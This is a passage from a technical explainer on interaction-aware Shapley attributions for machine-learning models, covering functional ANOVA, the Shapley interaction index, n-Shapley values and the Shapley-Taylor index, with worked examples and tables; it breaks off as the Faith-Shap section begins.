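For larger problems, the coefficients come from a system of linear equations with one unknown for each possible combination of categories. Computing the full decomposition and its Shapley values took half a second for a data set with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one with 12,960. With many more combinations, the exact calculation becomes impractical and has to be approximated.

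A second difficulty is that when some combinations of feature values never occur, different sets of components can produce the same predictions for everyone in the data. Ferrere and colleagues prefer simple components, so their algorithm considers the functions one at a time, starting with main effects, and skips any that add nothing new on the observed combinations. They tried it on $\operatorname{sign}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3)$, with $x_3$ always equal to $x_2$. The algorithm reached $x_2$ first, so $x_3$ received no credit even though the model uses it. If $x_3$ had been listed before $x_2$, $x_2$ would have received no credit instead.

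The formula is presented as valid for any categorical distribution, but its orthogonality also depends on every combination being possible. With two yes-or-no features and no one who has both, the interaction function averages −1 instead of the 0 that orthogonality requires. The algorithm skips the function here because main effects already fit all three remaining combinations. On a three-by-three grid without its last combination, it would need three such functions, none of which averages zero.

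*Generalized Functional ANOVA in Closed-Form* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, May 2026, since retitled) uses the same technique for continuous features. It rescales the features to lie between −1 and 1 and replaces the differences of indicators with Legendre polynomials, which all integrate to zero over this range except the constant one. For a group $S$, each basis function is a product of one such polynomial per feature, divided by the density $p_S(x_S)$.

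They prove that every function with finite variance is a unique and stable combination of these basis functions, and that the terms for each group of features add up to that group's component. The proof assumes that the joint density is bounded above and away from zero, so it doesn't cover data in which some combinations of feature values cannot occur. A lender's data violate this assumption because no nineteen-year-old has thirty years of payment history. The explicit solution therefore has no guarantee for such data, which is also where the interventional rule is most open to criticism.

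The estimator needs only a data sample and the model's predictions:

1. Rescale the features and estimate the density of each feature and, if wanted, each pair.
2. Compute the basis functions up to a chosen order and polynomial degree, replacing very small estimated densities with a minimum such as 0.01 so that the division does not blow up.
3. Select the useful basis functions and fit their coefficients to the predictions by least squares.

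Ferrere and colleagues applied it to neural networks, boosted trees and additive models trained on six standard data sets. With main effects alone or with pairwise effects added, the components reproduced 85% to 100% of the variance of the predictions, and no fit took much longer than 11 seconds. They describe these experiments as a proof of concept and do not yet have a theory of how errors in the estimated densities affect the components.

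### True to the model or true to the data

Two binary features that always agree illustrate the disagreement over whether to use the interventional or observational rule. Suppose each feature is 1 for half the population. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ then make the same prediction for everyone in the population. The table gives their Shapley values at $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Interventional | Observational |
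|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Someone who wants explanations to be true to the model will prefer the interventional column, because the outputs of the three formulas would change differently if one input changed and the other stayed fixed.

Someone who wants explanations to be true to the data can reply that nobody will ever see the three models disagree. The interventional values differ only because the models make different predictions for people with unequal features, and the training data contained no such people. A model's predictions for them can be arbitrary, so an explanation that depends on those predictions may describe an accident of training. This matters little for additive models but can matter a great deal for models with interactions.

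The observational rule is also useful for finding out which measurements carry information, because its $v(S)$ is the best guess at the prediction, in squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. This fits the advice of Chen and colleagues to choose between the two rules by purpose.

Using a fixed reference input avoids estimating any distribution and needs only one model evaluation for each set of features. It suits questions with a natural comparison, such as why one applicant scored lower than another. Without such a comparison, the Shapley values can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of reference. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, the reference $(0, 0)$ gives Shapley values of 1 and 1, while $(1, 1)$ gives 1 and 0, and $(-1, -1)$ gives 0 and 1.

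Fumagalli and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on these three rules with four standard normal features, setting every pairwise correlation to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome was

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so the fourth feature was irrelevant. They fitted a model of the correct form and explained its prediction at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, repeating the experiment 30 times. At a correlation of 0 the three rules agreed. Higher correlations left the reference-input explanations unchanged and mainly affected the pure effects under the interventional rule. The observational explanations changed most, and at 0.9 the irrelevant feature had about as large a pure effect as the others.

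At a correlation of 0.9, exact calculation from the formula gives an average prediction of 0.9 and a prediction of 8 at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which leaves 7.1 to explain. Under the observational rule, the pure effect is 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for the irrelevant one, because learning that any one feature equals 1 suggests that the others are close to 1 too. The full effects are 0.14, 0.14, 0.11 and 0, because any three features nearly determine the fourth. This distortion gives the irrelevant feature a Shapley value of about 1.7 when its effect is averaged over all the stages at which it could be added.

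The experiment mostly illustrates the definitions, since the model and the distribution were known, and it did not include the generalized functional ANOVA. It does show that comparing pure and full effects is a poor test for interactions under the observational rule, because correlation alone would make the two effects differ even in a model without interactions.

The generalized functional ANOVA is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. It uses only predictions for people who could exist, but it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. When two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, no rule limited to those predictions can distinguish them, so the decomposition is not unique. If they have the same value for 99.9% of people, the decomposition is unique and assigns all the credit to the feature the model uses. But the evidence for that assignment comes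 entirely from the one person in a thousand whose features differ, and a sample of a few hundred people may well include no one like that.

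## The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value mixes its main effect with shares of its interactions, whichever rule an analyst uses to remove features. An interaction index separates some of these effects by assigning numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. Listing every component would separate them all, but ten features give 1,023 components, and few people would read much beyond the pairs. An index that stops at pairs or triples needs a rule for handling the components it leaves out.

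### Discrete derivatives

Interaction indices start from a measure of what two features do together beyond what each does alone. If the features in $T$ are already known, the discrete derivative for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}v(T) = \bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is what feature $i$ adds when $j$ is known, and the second is what it adds when $j$ is unknown.

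For the applicant in the running example, with nothing else known, the discrete derivative is (50 − 20) − (10 − 0) = 20. A positive number means the two features reinforce each other, and a negative one means they partly replace each other. If an applicant has a high income and a flawless history, and the reference applicant has neither, the discrete derivative for the lender who requires only one of the two advantages is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. For a lender who required both, it would be (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1.

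For a group $S$ of any size, the discrete derivative is

$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

When $T$ is empty, the discrete derivative is the Möbius transform $m(S)$. Otherwise it also includes every component that combines all of $S$ with members of $T$. For example, consider the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with independent features that average zero. When no other feature is known, the discrete derivative for features 1 and 2 is 1, which comes from $x_1x_2$. When feature 3 is known, it is 2, because $x_1x_2x_3$ also contributes.

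### The index as an average over random orders

Since the discrete derivative depends on what is already known, a single number for a group has to be an average. Michel Grabisch defined such an average for groups of any size in 1997, extending an index for pairs from 1993 by Murofushi and Soneda. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then derived it from axioms. The Shapley interaction index of a group $S$ is

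$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-|S|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\;\delta_S v(T)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) explains where the weights come from. It treats the members of $S$ as one player and puts this player and the other features in a random order. The index is the discrete derivative of $S$ given the features that come before this player, averaged over all such orders. If $S$ contains a single feature, this is the usual procedure for computing the Shapley value.

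In the three-feature example, feature 3 comes before the fused pair $\{1,2\}$ half the time, so the index of the pair is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5. More generally, a component that contains $S$ and $k$ other features counts only if all $k$ of them come before the fused player. That happens in a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the orders, so

$$I(S) = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{m(S \cup K)}{|K|+1}$$

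A pair therefore gets its own component in full, half of each triple component that contains it, a third of each four-way component, and so on.

### The recursive axiom

Three of the axioms adapt familiar ones: the index must be linear in $v$, it must treat features alike whatever their labels, and a feature that adds the same amount to every group must have no interactions. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, point out that any index with these properties is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Many indices have this form.

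Grabisch and Roubens chose among them with a recursive axiom. As Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) explain in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, the interaction of a group equals the interaction of its other members when one member $j$ is present, minus their interaction when $j$ is absent. For a pair, this is the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always known, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is never known. If the Shapley value of the applicant's income is 30 points when the lender always knows the payment history and 10 when the lender never does, the interaction is 20. Applying the axiom repeatedly gives the index for every larger group from the Shapley values. Starting from Banzhaf values instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

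An equivalent version of the axiom merges the features into a single player. For a pair, the index is the merged player's Shapley value minus each feature's Shapley value in the game without the other, which here is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) accordingly interprets a positive index to mean that the importance of two features together is greater than the sum of their separate importances.

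*Faith-Shap* (2022) calls the recursive axiom less "natural" than the others because its only purpose is to make the index unique. Gevaert and Saeys report the same criticism but also describe a replacement axiom that leads to the same index. If the members of a group contribute nothing until all of them are present, the replacement requires the group's interaction to equal its value as a single player. This condition is much easier to accept, so the criticism applies more to the original derivation than to the index itself.

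### Why the numbers do not add up

A more serious problem is that the index is not efficient. Its values for single features are the Shapley values, which already add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline before any interactions are counted. The table shows this for the three-feature example, where the prediction is 5 and the baseline is 0.

| Group | Component | Shapley interaction index |
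|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 11/6 |
| {2} | 1 | 11/6 |
| {3} | 1 | 4/3 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 3/2 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8.5 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index inflates interactions even among pairs alone. Their example is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They would expect the three pairs to share the last term and get $c/3$ each. The index gives each pair $c/2$, or $3c/2$ in total. The inflation grows with the number of features in the interaction, so no fixed correction would help. If a product of $n$ features is worth 1, the pairs add up to $n/2$, or 5 for ten features.

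Their second example is a majority vote. With three features, let $v$ be 1 if at least two are known and 0 otherwise. Every pair then has an index of 0, although no feature alone makes $v$ equal 1, and the group of all three has an index of −2. The exact values for odd numbers of features show that, for larger majorities, the total over all groups grows without bound in magnitude and keeps changing sign.

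| Features | Single features, total | Larger groups, total | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | −34 | −33 |
| 9 | 1 | 190 | 191 |

The amount to be divided is 1 in every row. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that, within any one majority function, all groups of two or more features have indices of the same sign. This holds for the sizes in the table if zeros are ignored, but it fails for four features. With a threshold of two, each group of three has an index of −1/2 and the group of four has an index of 3.

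With three features, two of them reinforce each other when the third is unknown, because together they form a majority, so the discrete derivative is 1. When the third is known, either of the two is enough for a majority, and the discrete derivative is −1. The index of 0 is the average of these two values. The component of the whole group is −2 because the components of the three pairs add up to 3, but the value of all three features together is 1.

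Some of the growth also comes from the majority function itself. The Möbius transform and the index both assign 70 to the group of all nine features. The transform's other components offset this, bringing its total to 1. The index's other values don't, so the index can't be used as it stands to divide a prediction among groups. It may still suit someone who wants to know how two features affect each other on average, which is the question Grabisch and Roubens's axioms address. Dhamdhere and colleagues' own index replaces the recursive axiom with efficiency and an "interaction distribution" axiom, which keeps larger interactions out of the values for groups below the maximum size.

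### SHAP interaction values

If an explanation stops at pairs, a simple subtraction restores the total. Scott Lundberg and his co-authors proposed it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* and again in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which a journal published in 2020. They keep the Shapley interaction index for pairs, split it equally between the two features, and define a feature's main effect as whatever remains of its Shapley value:

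$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(\{i,j\})$$

The results, called SHAP interaction values, fit in a square table with the main effects on the diagonal. The table for the applicant looks like this.

| | Income | Payment history | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Payment history | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four inner entries add up to 50, and each row adds up to a Shapley value. The diagonal entries also equal the true main effects here, because with only two features, no interaction can involve more than two.

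When a model has interactions among three or more features, the remainder is no longer the main effect. In the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, each feature has a Shapley value of $1 + c/3$ and belongs to two pairs, each with an interaction index of $c/2$. Subtracting half of each index leaves $1 - c/6$. Dhamdhere and colleagues give $1 - c/3$ and conclude that the main effects turn negative when $c$ exceeds 3. The correct threshold is 6, but they are right that the main effects can turn negative. If $c$ is 12, the table shows a main effect of −1 for every feature, although each one raises the prediction by 1 on its own.

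### The recursion for n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg extended the subtraction to groups of any size. Their n-Shapley values $\Phi_S^n$ cover all groups of at most $n$ features. For $n = 1$ they are the Shapley values, and each further order follows from the previous one:

$$\Phi_S^n = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = n \\[4pt] \Phi_S^{n-1} + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |S|+|K| = n}} I(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < n \end{cases}$$

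In words, the explanation adds the groups of size $n$, with their Shapley interaction index, and corrects every smaller group for the new groups that contain it. The correction factors are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. They satisfy $B_0 = 1$ and

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{r+1}{k} B_k = 0 \quad \text{for every } r \ge 1$$

This identity is what keeps the total fixed. When pairs enter the explanation, each one adds its own index and takes half of it from both of its members, so the total does not change. When triples enter, each one adds its index, takes half of it from its three pairs and returns a sixth of it to its three features. The net change is

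$$1 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0$$

The second-order n-Shapley values are the SHAP interaction values, except that each pair of features has one entry with its full interaction index instead of two entries with half each.

For the three-feature majority function, the sequence runs as follows.

| Order of explanation | Each feature | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
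| 1 | 1/3 | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The totals are now correct at every order, but the second row still shows no interactions. A model in which each feature added 1/3 would have the same first two rows. Efficiency therefore resolves only part of the objection to the index, because a triple component can still hide the pairs.

The last row is the Möbius transform, and the same happens in general. If $n = d$, the n-Shapley values are the components of the Shapley-GAM. To see why, unroll the recursion, which gives

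$$\Phi_S^d = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S} B_{|K|}\, I(S \cup K)$$

and replace each index by its formula in terms of components. The total coefficient of a component with $b \ge 1$ features outside $S$ is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{b} \binom{b}{k}\frac{B_k}{b-k+1} = \frac{1}{b+1}\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{b+1}{k}B_k = 0$$

Only the component of $S$ itself remains. So as $n$ increases, the n-Shapley values go from one number per feature to the full decomposition. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which covers value functions based on causal models, recommends n-Shapley values for showing synergies and redundancies that single-feature values miss.

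### How larger components enter the smaller groups

Between these two extremes, n-Shapley values have the form described in the recovery theorem, with the following weights for the components too large to list:

$$\Phi_S^n = f_S + \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |S|+|K| > n}} C_{n-|S|,\,|K|}\; f_{S \cup K}, \qquad C_{a,b} = \sum_{k=0}^{a} \binom{b}{k} \frac{B_k}{1+b-k}$$

Bordt and von Luxburg's paper prints $\binom{a}{k}$ in place of $\binom{b}{k}$, which is a slip, since the preceding step of their own proof leads to $\binom{b}{k}$. A triple component in a second-order explanation shows the difference. Each pair gets $C_{0,1} = 1/2$ of it under either version. Each feature gets

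$$C_{1,2} = \tfrac{1}{3} + 2 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{6}$$

and the shares add up to $3/2 - 1/2 = 1$. With the printed binomial, each feature would get 1/12 and the shares would add up to 7/4, which contradicts efficiency. *InstaSHAP* (2025) tabulates the coefficients for components of up to 20 features and also has 1/2 and −1/6.

The shares in those tables can be extreme. In a second-order explanation, a component of $t$ features contributes $1/(t-1)$ of itself to each pair and $-(t-2)/(2t)$ to each feature. If a ten-way component is worth 1, the pairs receive 5 in total and the single features −4. A 20-way component contributes 10 to the pairs and −9 to the features. In a third-order explanation of the same 20-way component, the triples receive about 63, the pairs −85 and the single features 23. The inflation that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized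 therefore remains, balanced by negative numbers elsewhere in the explanation. A large pair value in a low-order explanation may come from a genuine pair interaction or from a much smaller component of many features.

Splitting each group's n-Shapley value equally among its members recovers the ordinary Shapley values, whatever the order n, just as it does for components. Bordt and von Luxburg use this to draw an explanation as a bar chart. Each feature has a stack of colored segments, one color for each order, and the signed segments add up to its Shapley value. The chart shows how much of a feature's credit comes from interactions of each order, but usually not which other features are involved.

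A list of individual groups can be easier to interpret when the features are words. Fumagalli and colleagues computed third-order values for a film review excerpt, using a language model trained to classify reviews as favorable or unfavorable. The pairs ("is", "not") and ("not", "bad") had strongly positive interactions, as did the triple ("'ll", "love", "this"). Single-word values would have split the effect of "not bad" between two words that are both usually negative.

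Raising the order also changes the scatter plots of feature values against attributions. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a nearest-neighbor classifier, which bases each prediction on the most similar people in the training data, to predict from ten characteristics whether someone earns more than $50,000. Plotted against age, the ordinary Shapley values of age (order 1) were widely scattered. The scatter shrank at order 2 and again at order 4. At order 10 the points formed a single curve, the main effect of age, because the explanation then listed every interaction separately.

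## The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index in the 2020 paper where they criticize the Shapley interaction index. It keeps the total correct without the large offsetting numbers that n-Shapley values can produce. In a second-order explanation, for example, n-Shapley values can turn one interaction among ten features into large positive numbers for the pairs and large negative numbers for the single features.

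For an explanation of order 2, the procedure has two steps:

1. Each feature gets the change in $v$ when it is added to nothing, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$.
2. The features then arrive one at a time in a random order. Each pair gets its discrete derivative given the features that arrived before both of its members, averaged over all orders.

For the applicant in the running example, income gets 10 points and payment history gets 20. No other feature can come before the pair, so the pair's discrete derivative is 20 in both orders. The three numbers add up to 50.

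With three features, a pair's discrete derivative can depend on the order of arrival. In the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the discrete derivative for features 1 and 2 was 1 without feature 3 and 2 with it. Feature 3 arrives before both of them in two of the six orders, so the pair gets $(4 \times 1 + 2 \times 2)/6 = 4/3$. The pair got 3/2 under the Shapley interaction index, which treats it as one player.

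| Group | Component | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | n-Shapley values, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 each | 1 each | 5/6 each |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | | |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley-Taylor value of each single feature equals that feature's component. The index splits the three-way component, which a second-order explanation has no term for, equally among the three pairs.

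### Groups of any size

For an explanation of order $n$, the index is

$$\mathrm{ST}_n(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < n \\[6pt] \dfrac{n}{d} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\delta_S v(T)}{\binom{d-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S| = n \end{cases}$$

Every group below the top size gets its own component. A group of the top size gets a weighted average of its discrete derivatives, where the weight of $T$ is the probability that exactly the features in $T$ arrive before every member of $S$. This requires the features in $T$ to fill the first $|T|$ places, which has probability $1/\binom{d}{|T|}$. The next arrival must then be one of the $n$ members of $S$, which has probability $n/(d-|T|)$. Their product is the weight in the formula.

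At order 1 there are no smaller groups, and the formula gives the Shapley value. At order $d$ it gives the Möbius transform. The n-Shapley values are the same at these two orders, but each increase in order can change the value of every group. Raising the order of a Shapley-Taylor explanation by one changes only the groups that were previously the largest. Their values become equal to their components and stay there at higher orders. In the example, moving to order 3 lowers the value of the pair $\{1,2\}$ from 4/3 to 1, gives the triple a value of 1, and leaves the single features unchanged.

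The index can be used with any value function, and the general framework of Gevaert and Saeys covers it in this form. The choice between the interventional and observational rules therefore matters, as it does for the Shapley value. Under the observational rule, both can give credit to a feature the model does not use.

### The interaction distribution axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the index from five axioms. The Shapley interaction index also satisfies three of them: linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. The fourth is efficiency, which here applies to the sum of the values of all groups of up to $n$ features.

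For single-feature explanations these four are enough. The published version of the paper explains why they are not enough for pairs. Take the single-term game for a group of $t \ge 2$ features, which pays 1 when all of them are present. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature or pair from outside the group. Symmetry gives each of the $t$ features the same share $a$ and each pair of them the same share $b$. Efficiency then requires

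$$t\,a + \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,b = 1$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. For $t = 3$, the shares $a = 0$ and $b = 1/3$ satisfy it, and so do the n-Shapley shares, $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$. Choosing one solution requires another condition, and Dhamdhere and colleagues set $a$ to zero. Their fifth axiom, interaction distribution, does this for every order $n$. In the single-term game for a group $R$, the axiom assigns zero to any smaller group inside $R$ with fewer than $n$ features.

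The Shapley-Taylor index is the only index that satisfies all five axioms. Every value function is a weighted sum of single-term games (plus a constant), so by linearity the proof only needs to find the index's values in the game for a group $R$ of $t$ features. The dummy axiom gives zero to every group with a member outside $R$, which leaves two cases.

If $t \le n$, every smaller group inside $R$ has fewer than $n$ features, so it gets zero by the fifth axiom. $R$ then gets the whole value of 1 by efficiency.

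If $t > n$, the explanation cannot list $R$. Groups inside $R$ with fewer than $n$ features again get zero, so the groups of exactly $n$ features must share the 1. There are $\binom{t}{n}$ of them, and by symmetry they get equal shares:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{t}{n}}$$

So the axioms leave at most one index, and we still need to check that the random-order procedure produces these shares. For $t > n$, in any given order of arrival, the discrete derivative of a top-size group $S$ is 1 if $S$ consists of the last $n$ members of $R$ to arrive, because the rest of $R$ is then already present, and 0 otherwise. Each order therefore gives the whole payment to one group, and every group of $n$ features inside $R$ is equally likely to arrive last. At order 1 this is the usual argument for the Shapley value, in which the payment goes to the last member to arrive.

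In terms of components, a group $S$ of the top size gets

$$\mathrm{ST}_n(S) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{m(R)}{\binom{|R|}{n}}$$

The recovery theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg requires this form. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/45 of a ten-way component worth 1 and gives the single features nothing. The n-Shapley values for the same component are larger in magnitude, at 1/9 for each pair and −0.4 for each feature.

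Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, separate two requirements that the fifth axiom combines. The first, which n-Shapley values also satisfy, is that a component small enough to list should go entirely to its own group. The second is that a component too large to list should go only to groups of the top size. They call indices that meet the second requirement "top-distributing" and consider this an advantage or a disadvantage depending on what the user wants.

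Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example of an index without the second property applies the Shapley value twice, dividing each feature's Shapley value among the features again. In its plain form, this index splits up even genuine pair interactions. The applicant's 20-point interaction would become 5 points for income, 5 for payment history and 10 for the pair. They therefore also give a modified version that leaves components of one or two features unchanged and divides only larger ones this way. Each feature in a three-way component then gets 1/9 of it, and each pair gets 2/9.

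### A three-way cross

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare their index with the Shapley interaction index on the earlier model of three yes-or-no features,

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$$

Statisticians call the last term a cross. With all three features present, the prediction is $3 + c$.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | $1$ | $c/3$ | $3 + c$ |
| Shapley interaction index, adjusted main effects | $1 - c/6$ | $c/2$ | $3 + c$ |
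| Shapley value applied twice, modified | $1 + c/9$ | $2c/9$ | $3 + c$ |

The main effects in the first row are right, but the pair values are easy to misread. The model has no interaction between just two features, because the discrete derivative of every pair is zero when the third feature is absent. A different model, with no three-way cross and a term $\frac{c}{3}x_ix_j$ for each pair, would have the same second-order explanation, so only a third-order explanation can distinguish the two models.

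### The Taylor series behind the name

A Taylor series approximates a function far from a point by using its derivatives at that point. To get such a series from a value function, suppose each feature is known with probability $p$, independently of the others. All members of a group $S$ are then known with probability $p^{|S|}$, so the expected value of $v$ is

$$h(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} m(S)\, p^{|S|}$$

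This equals the baseline at $p = 0$ and the prediction at $p = 1$. The version with a separate probability for each feature is the multilinear extension of $v$, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972.

Expanding $h$ around 0 and stopping before order $n$ gives

$$h(1) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{h^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-p)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}\, h^{(n)}(p)\, dp$$

The term for $j$ is the sum of all components of order $j$, and so of the Shapley-Taylor values of all groups of that size. The integral is the remainder, which makes the formula exact. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it splits into one part for each group of $n$ features, and that each part is the group's index:

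$$\mathrm{ST}_n(S) = \int_0^1 n(1-p)^{n-1}\, D_S(p)\, dp$$

Here $D_S(p)$ is the expected discrete derivative of $S$ when each of the other features is known with probability $p$.

For the three-way cross, $h(p) = 3p + cp^3$. At order 2, the first-order term is 3, one for each feature. The discrete derivative of a pair is $c$ if the third feature is known and 0 otherwise, so $D_S(p) = cp$, and the integral is

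$$\int_0^1 2(1-p)\,cp\,dp = \frac{c}{3}$$

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) also compares the top order with a remainder, and describes efficiency as the index's main appeal.

The Shapley interaction index is the same integral with the constant weight 1 in place of $n(1-p)^{n-1}$. The Shapley-Taylor weight is largest near $p = 0$, so even the top-order values give the most weight to cases where most of the input is missing. The average of $p$ under this weight is $1/(n+1)$, which is one third for pairs and one quarter for triples, compared with one half for the Shapley interaction index.

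This series is written in terms of the probability of knowing features and doesn't use the slope of the model $f$ itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues left open whether a version that does could have a similar uniqueness theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later built gradient-based counterparts. They object that methods that only switch features on and off ignore the form of an interaction. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, with both features at 0 in the reference input, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the total, while Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101. The equal split is easier to defend than they suggest, since removing either feature reduces the product to zero.

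### Film reviews, house prices and reading comprehension

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on three models typical of the years before 2020 and small by current standards. Computing exact values requires evaluating $v$ on every subset of features, so for the two text tasks they used Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential words and computed interactions only among those.

The first model was a convolutional neural network that judged whether a film review was favorable. A word was removed by replacing its numerical representation with zeros. The index was computed on 100 test examples, and the paper reports some of the word pairs with large interactions, giving each interaction as a fraction of the total change in the score.

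| Excerpt | Interaction | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "whodunit won't be disappointed" | 0.778 | Negation |
| "A crisp psychological drama" | 0.48 | "Crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| "make a terrific effort" | −0.545 | Praise in the third person counts for less |

The first result is the most convincing, because readers can see that the negation reverses the meaning of "disappointed". The other two interpretations are guesses about why the network behaved as it did. In the second, the interaction was between "crisp" and the opening "A", which had almost no effect of its own. Moving the phrase to the middle of the review would have been a simple test. The examples were chosen for being interesting, so they do not indicate how often the network handled negation correctly.

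The second model was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicted Boston house prices from 13 features. It was trained on 385 records, with 121 held out for testing. Removing a feature meant setting it to its average. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, so when the predicted price was below average, the single-feature effects were negative and the pair values positive. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspected that correlation between the features caused this. Correlation doesn't affect a value function with a fixed reference input, so it could only have acted through what the forest learned. A simpler possible explanation is that a forest averages prices from its training data and cannot predict below the lowest of them, so the reductions from several features cannot keep adding up.

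The third model, QANet, answered questions by marking a passage in a paragraph. Earlier work had tested whether such models ignored important words in the question, but not which words in the paragraph the models matched with them. The interactions showed these matches directly. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacted with the same phrase in the paragraph. Single-word values could have marked all of these words as important without showing which ones the model matched.

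### What the lower orders ignore

In a second-order explanation, a feature's individual score depends only on the difference between knowing that feature alone and knowing nothing. The main objection, from *Faith-Shap*, is that the lower-order scores ignore all larger sets of features, so the top-order scores have to include everything left out. In its example, eleven people achieve nothing alone, so each gets an individual score of zero, however much they add to a team. For a film review, a word's individual score compares a one-word review with an empty one, and a model trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to either.

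The top order has a problem too, because efficiency fixes its total. Compare a majority vote among nine features with a rule that outputs 1 only when all nine are present. In both games, a single feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each feature gets zero and the total of 1 is divided equally among the 36 pairs. The second-order explanations are therefore identical, with 1/36 for every pair, although the majority vote needs only five features and the other game needs all nine. Second-order n-Shapley values do distinguish the games, giving each pair 0 in the majority vote and 1/8 in the other. Dhamdhere and colleagues count the majority vote as a success for their index because it shows that the function consists entirely of interactions. This is correct, but the explanation doesn't show how many features have to act together.

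They accept the loss because it keeps the lower orders free of higher interactions. If the index gives income a main effect of 10 points, none of those points comes from an interaction. Any explanation that is both short and efficient must have some mixing in its highest order, and they point out that the Shapley value mixes far more. Raising the order reduces the mixing but requires more computation and produces a longer list.

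The Shapley-Taylor index is useful for finding the components themselves, since it returns them exactly below the top order, and the top order can be read as a remainder. It is less useful as a short formula for what the model predicts when about half the features are known, because the lower-order values describe $v$ close to the empty set, and a Taylor polynomial can be badly wrong far from its expansion point.

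## Faith-Shap: interactions as the best-fitting polynomial

A short formula that predicts well for every set of known features, large or small, has to be fitted to all of those sets. Least squares is the standard way to do this, and ordinary Shapley values are already the result of such a fit. For the applicant in the running example, let the formula give $a$ points if income is known and another $b$ points if payment history is known. It must give the correct total when both are known, so $a + b = 50$. With one feature known, the value function is 10 for income and 20 for payment history, so the squared errors add up to

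$$(10 - a)^2 + (20 - b)^2$$

Under the constraint, the sum is smallest at $a = 20$ and $b = 30$, which are the Shapley values. The formula is 10 points too high for each feature alone because it splits the 20-point interaction equally between them.

With more than two features, some sets have to count more than others. The Shapley values are the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimize

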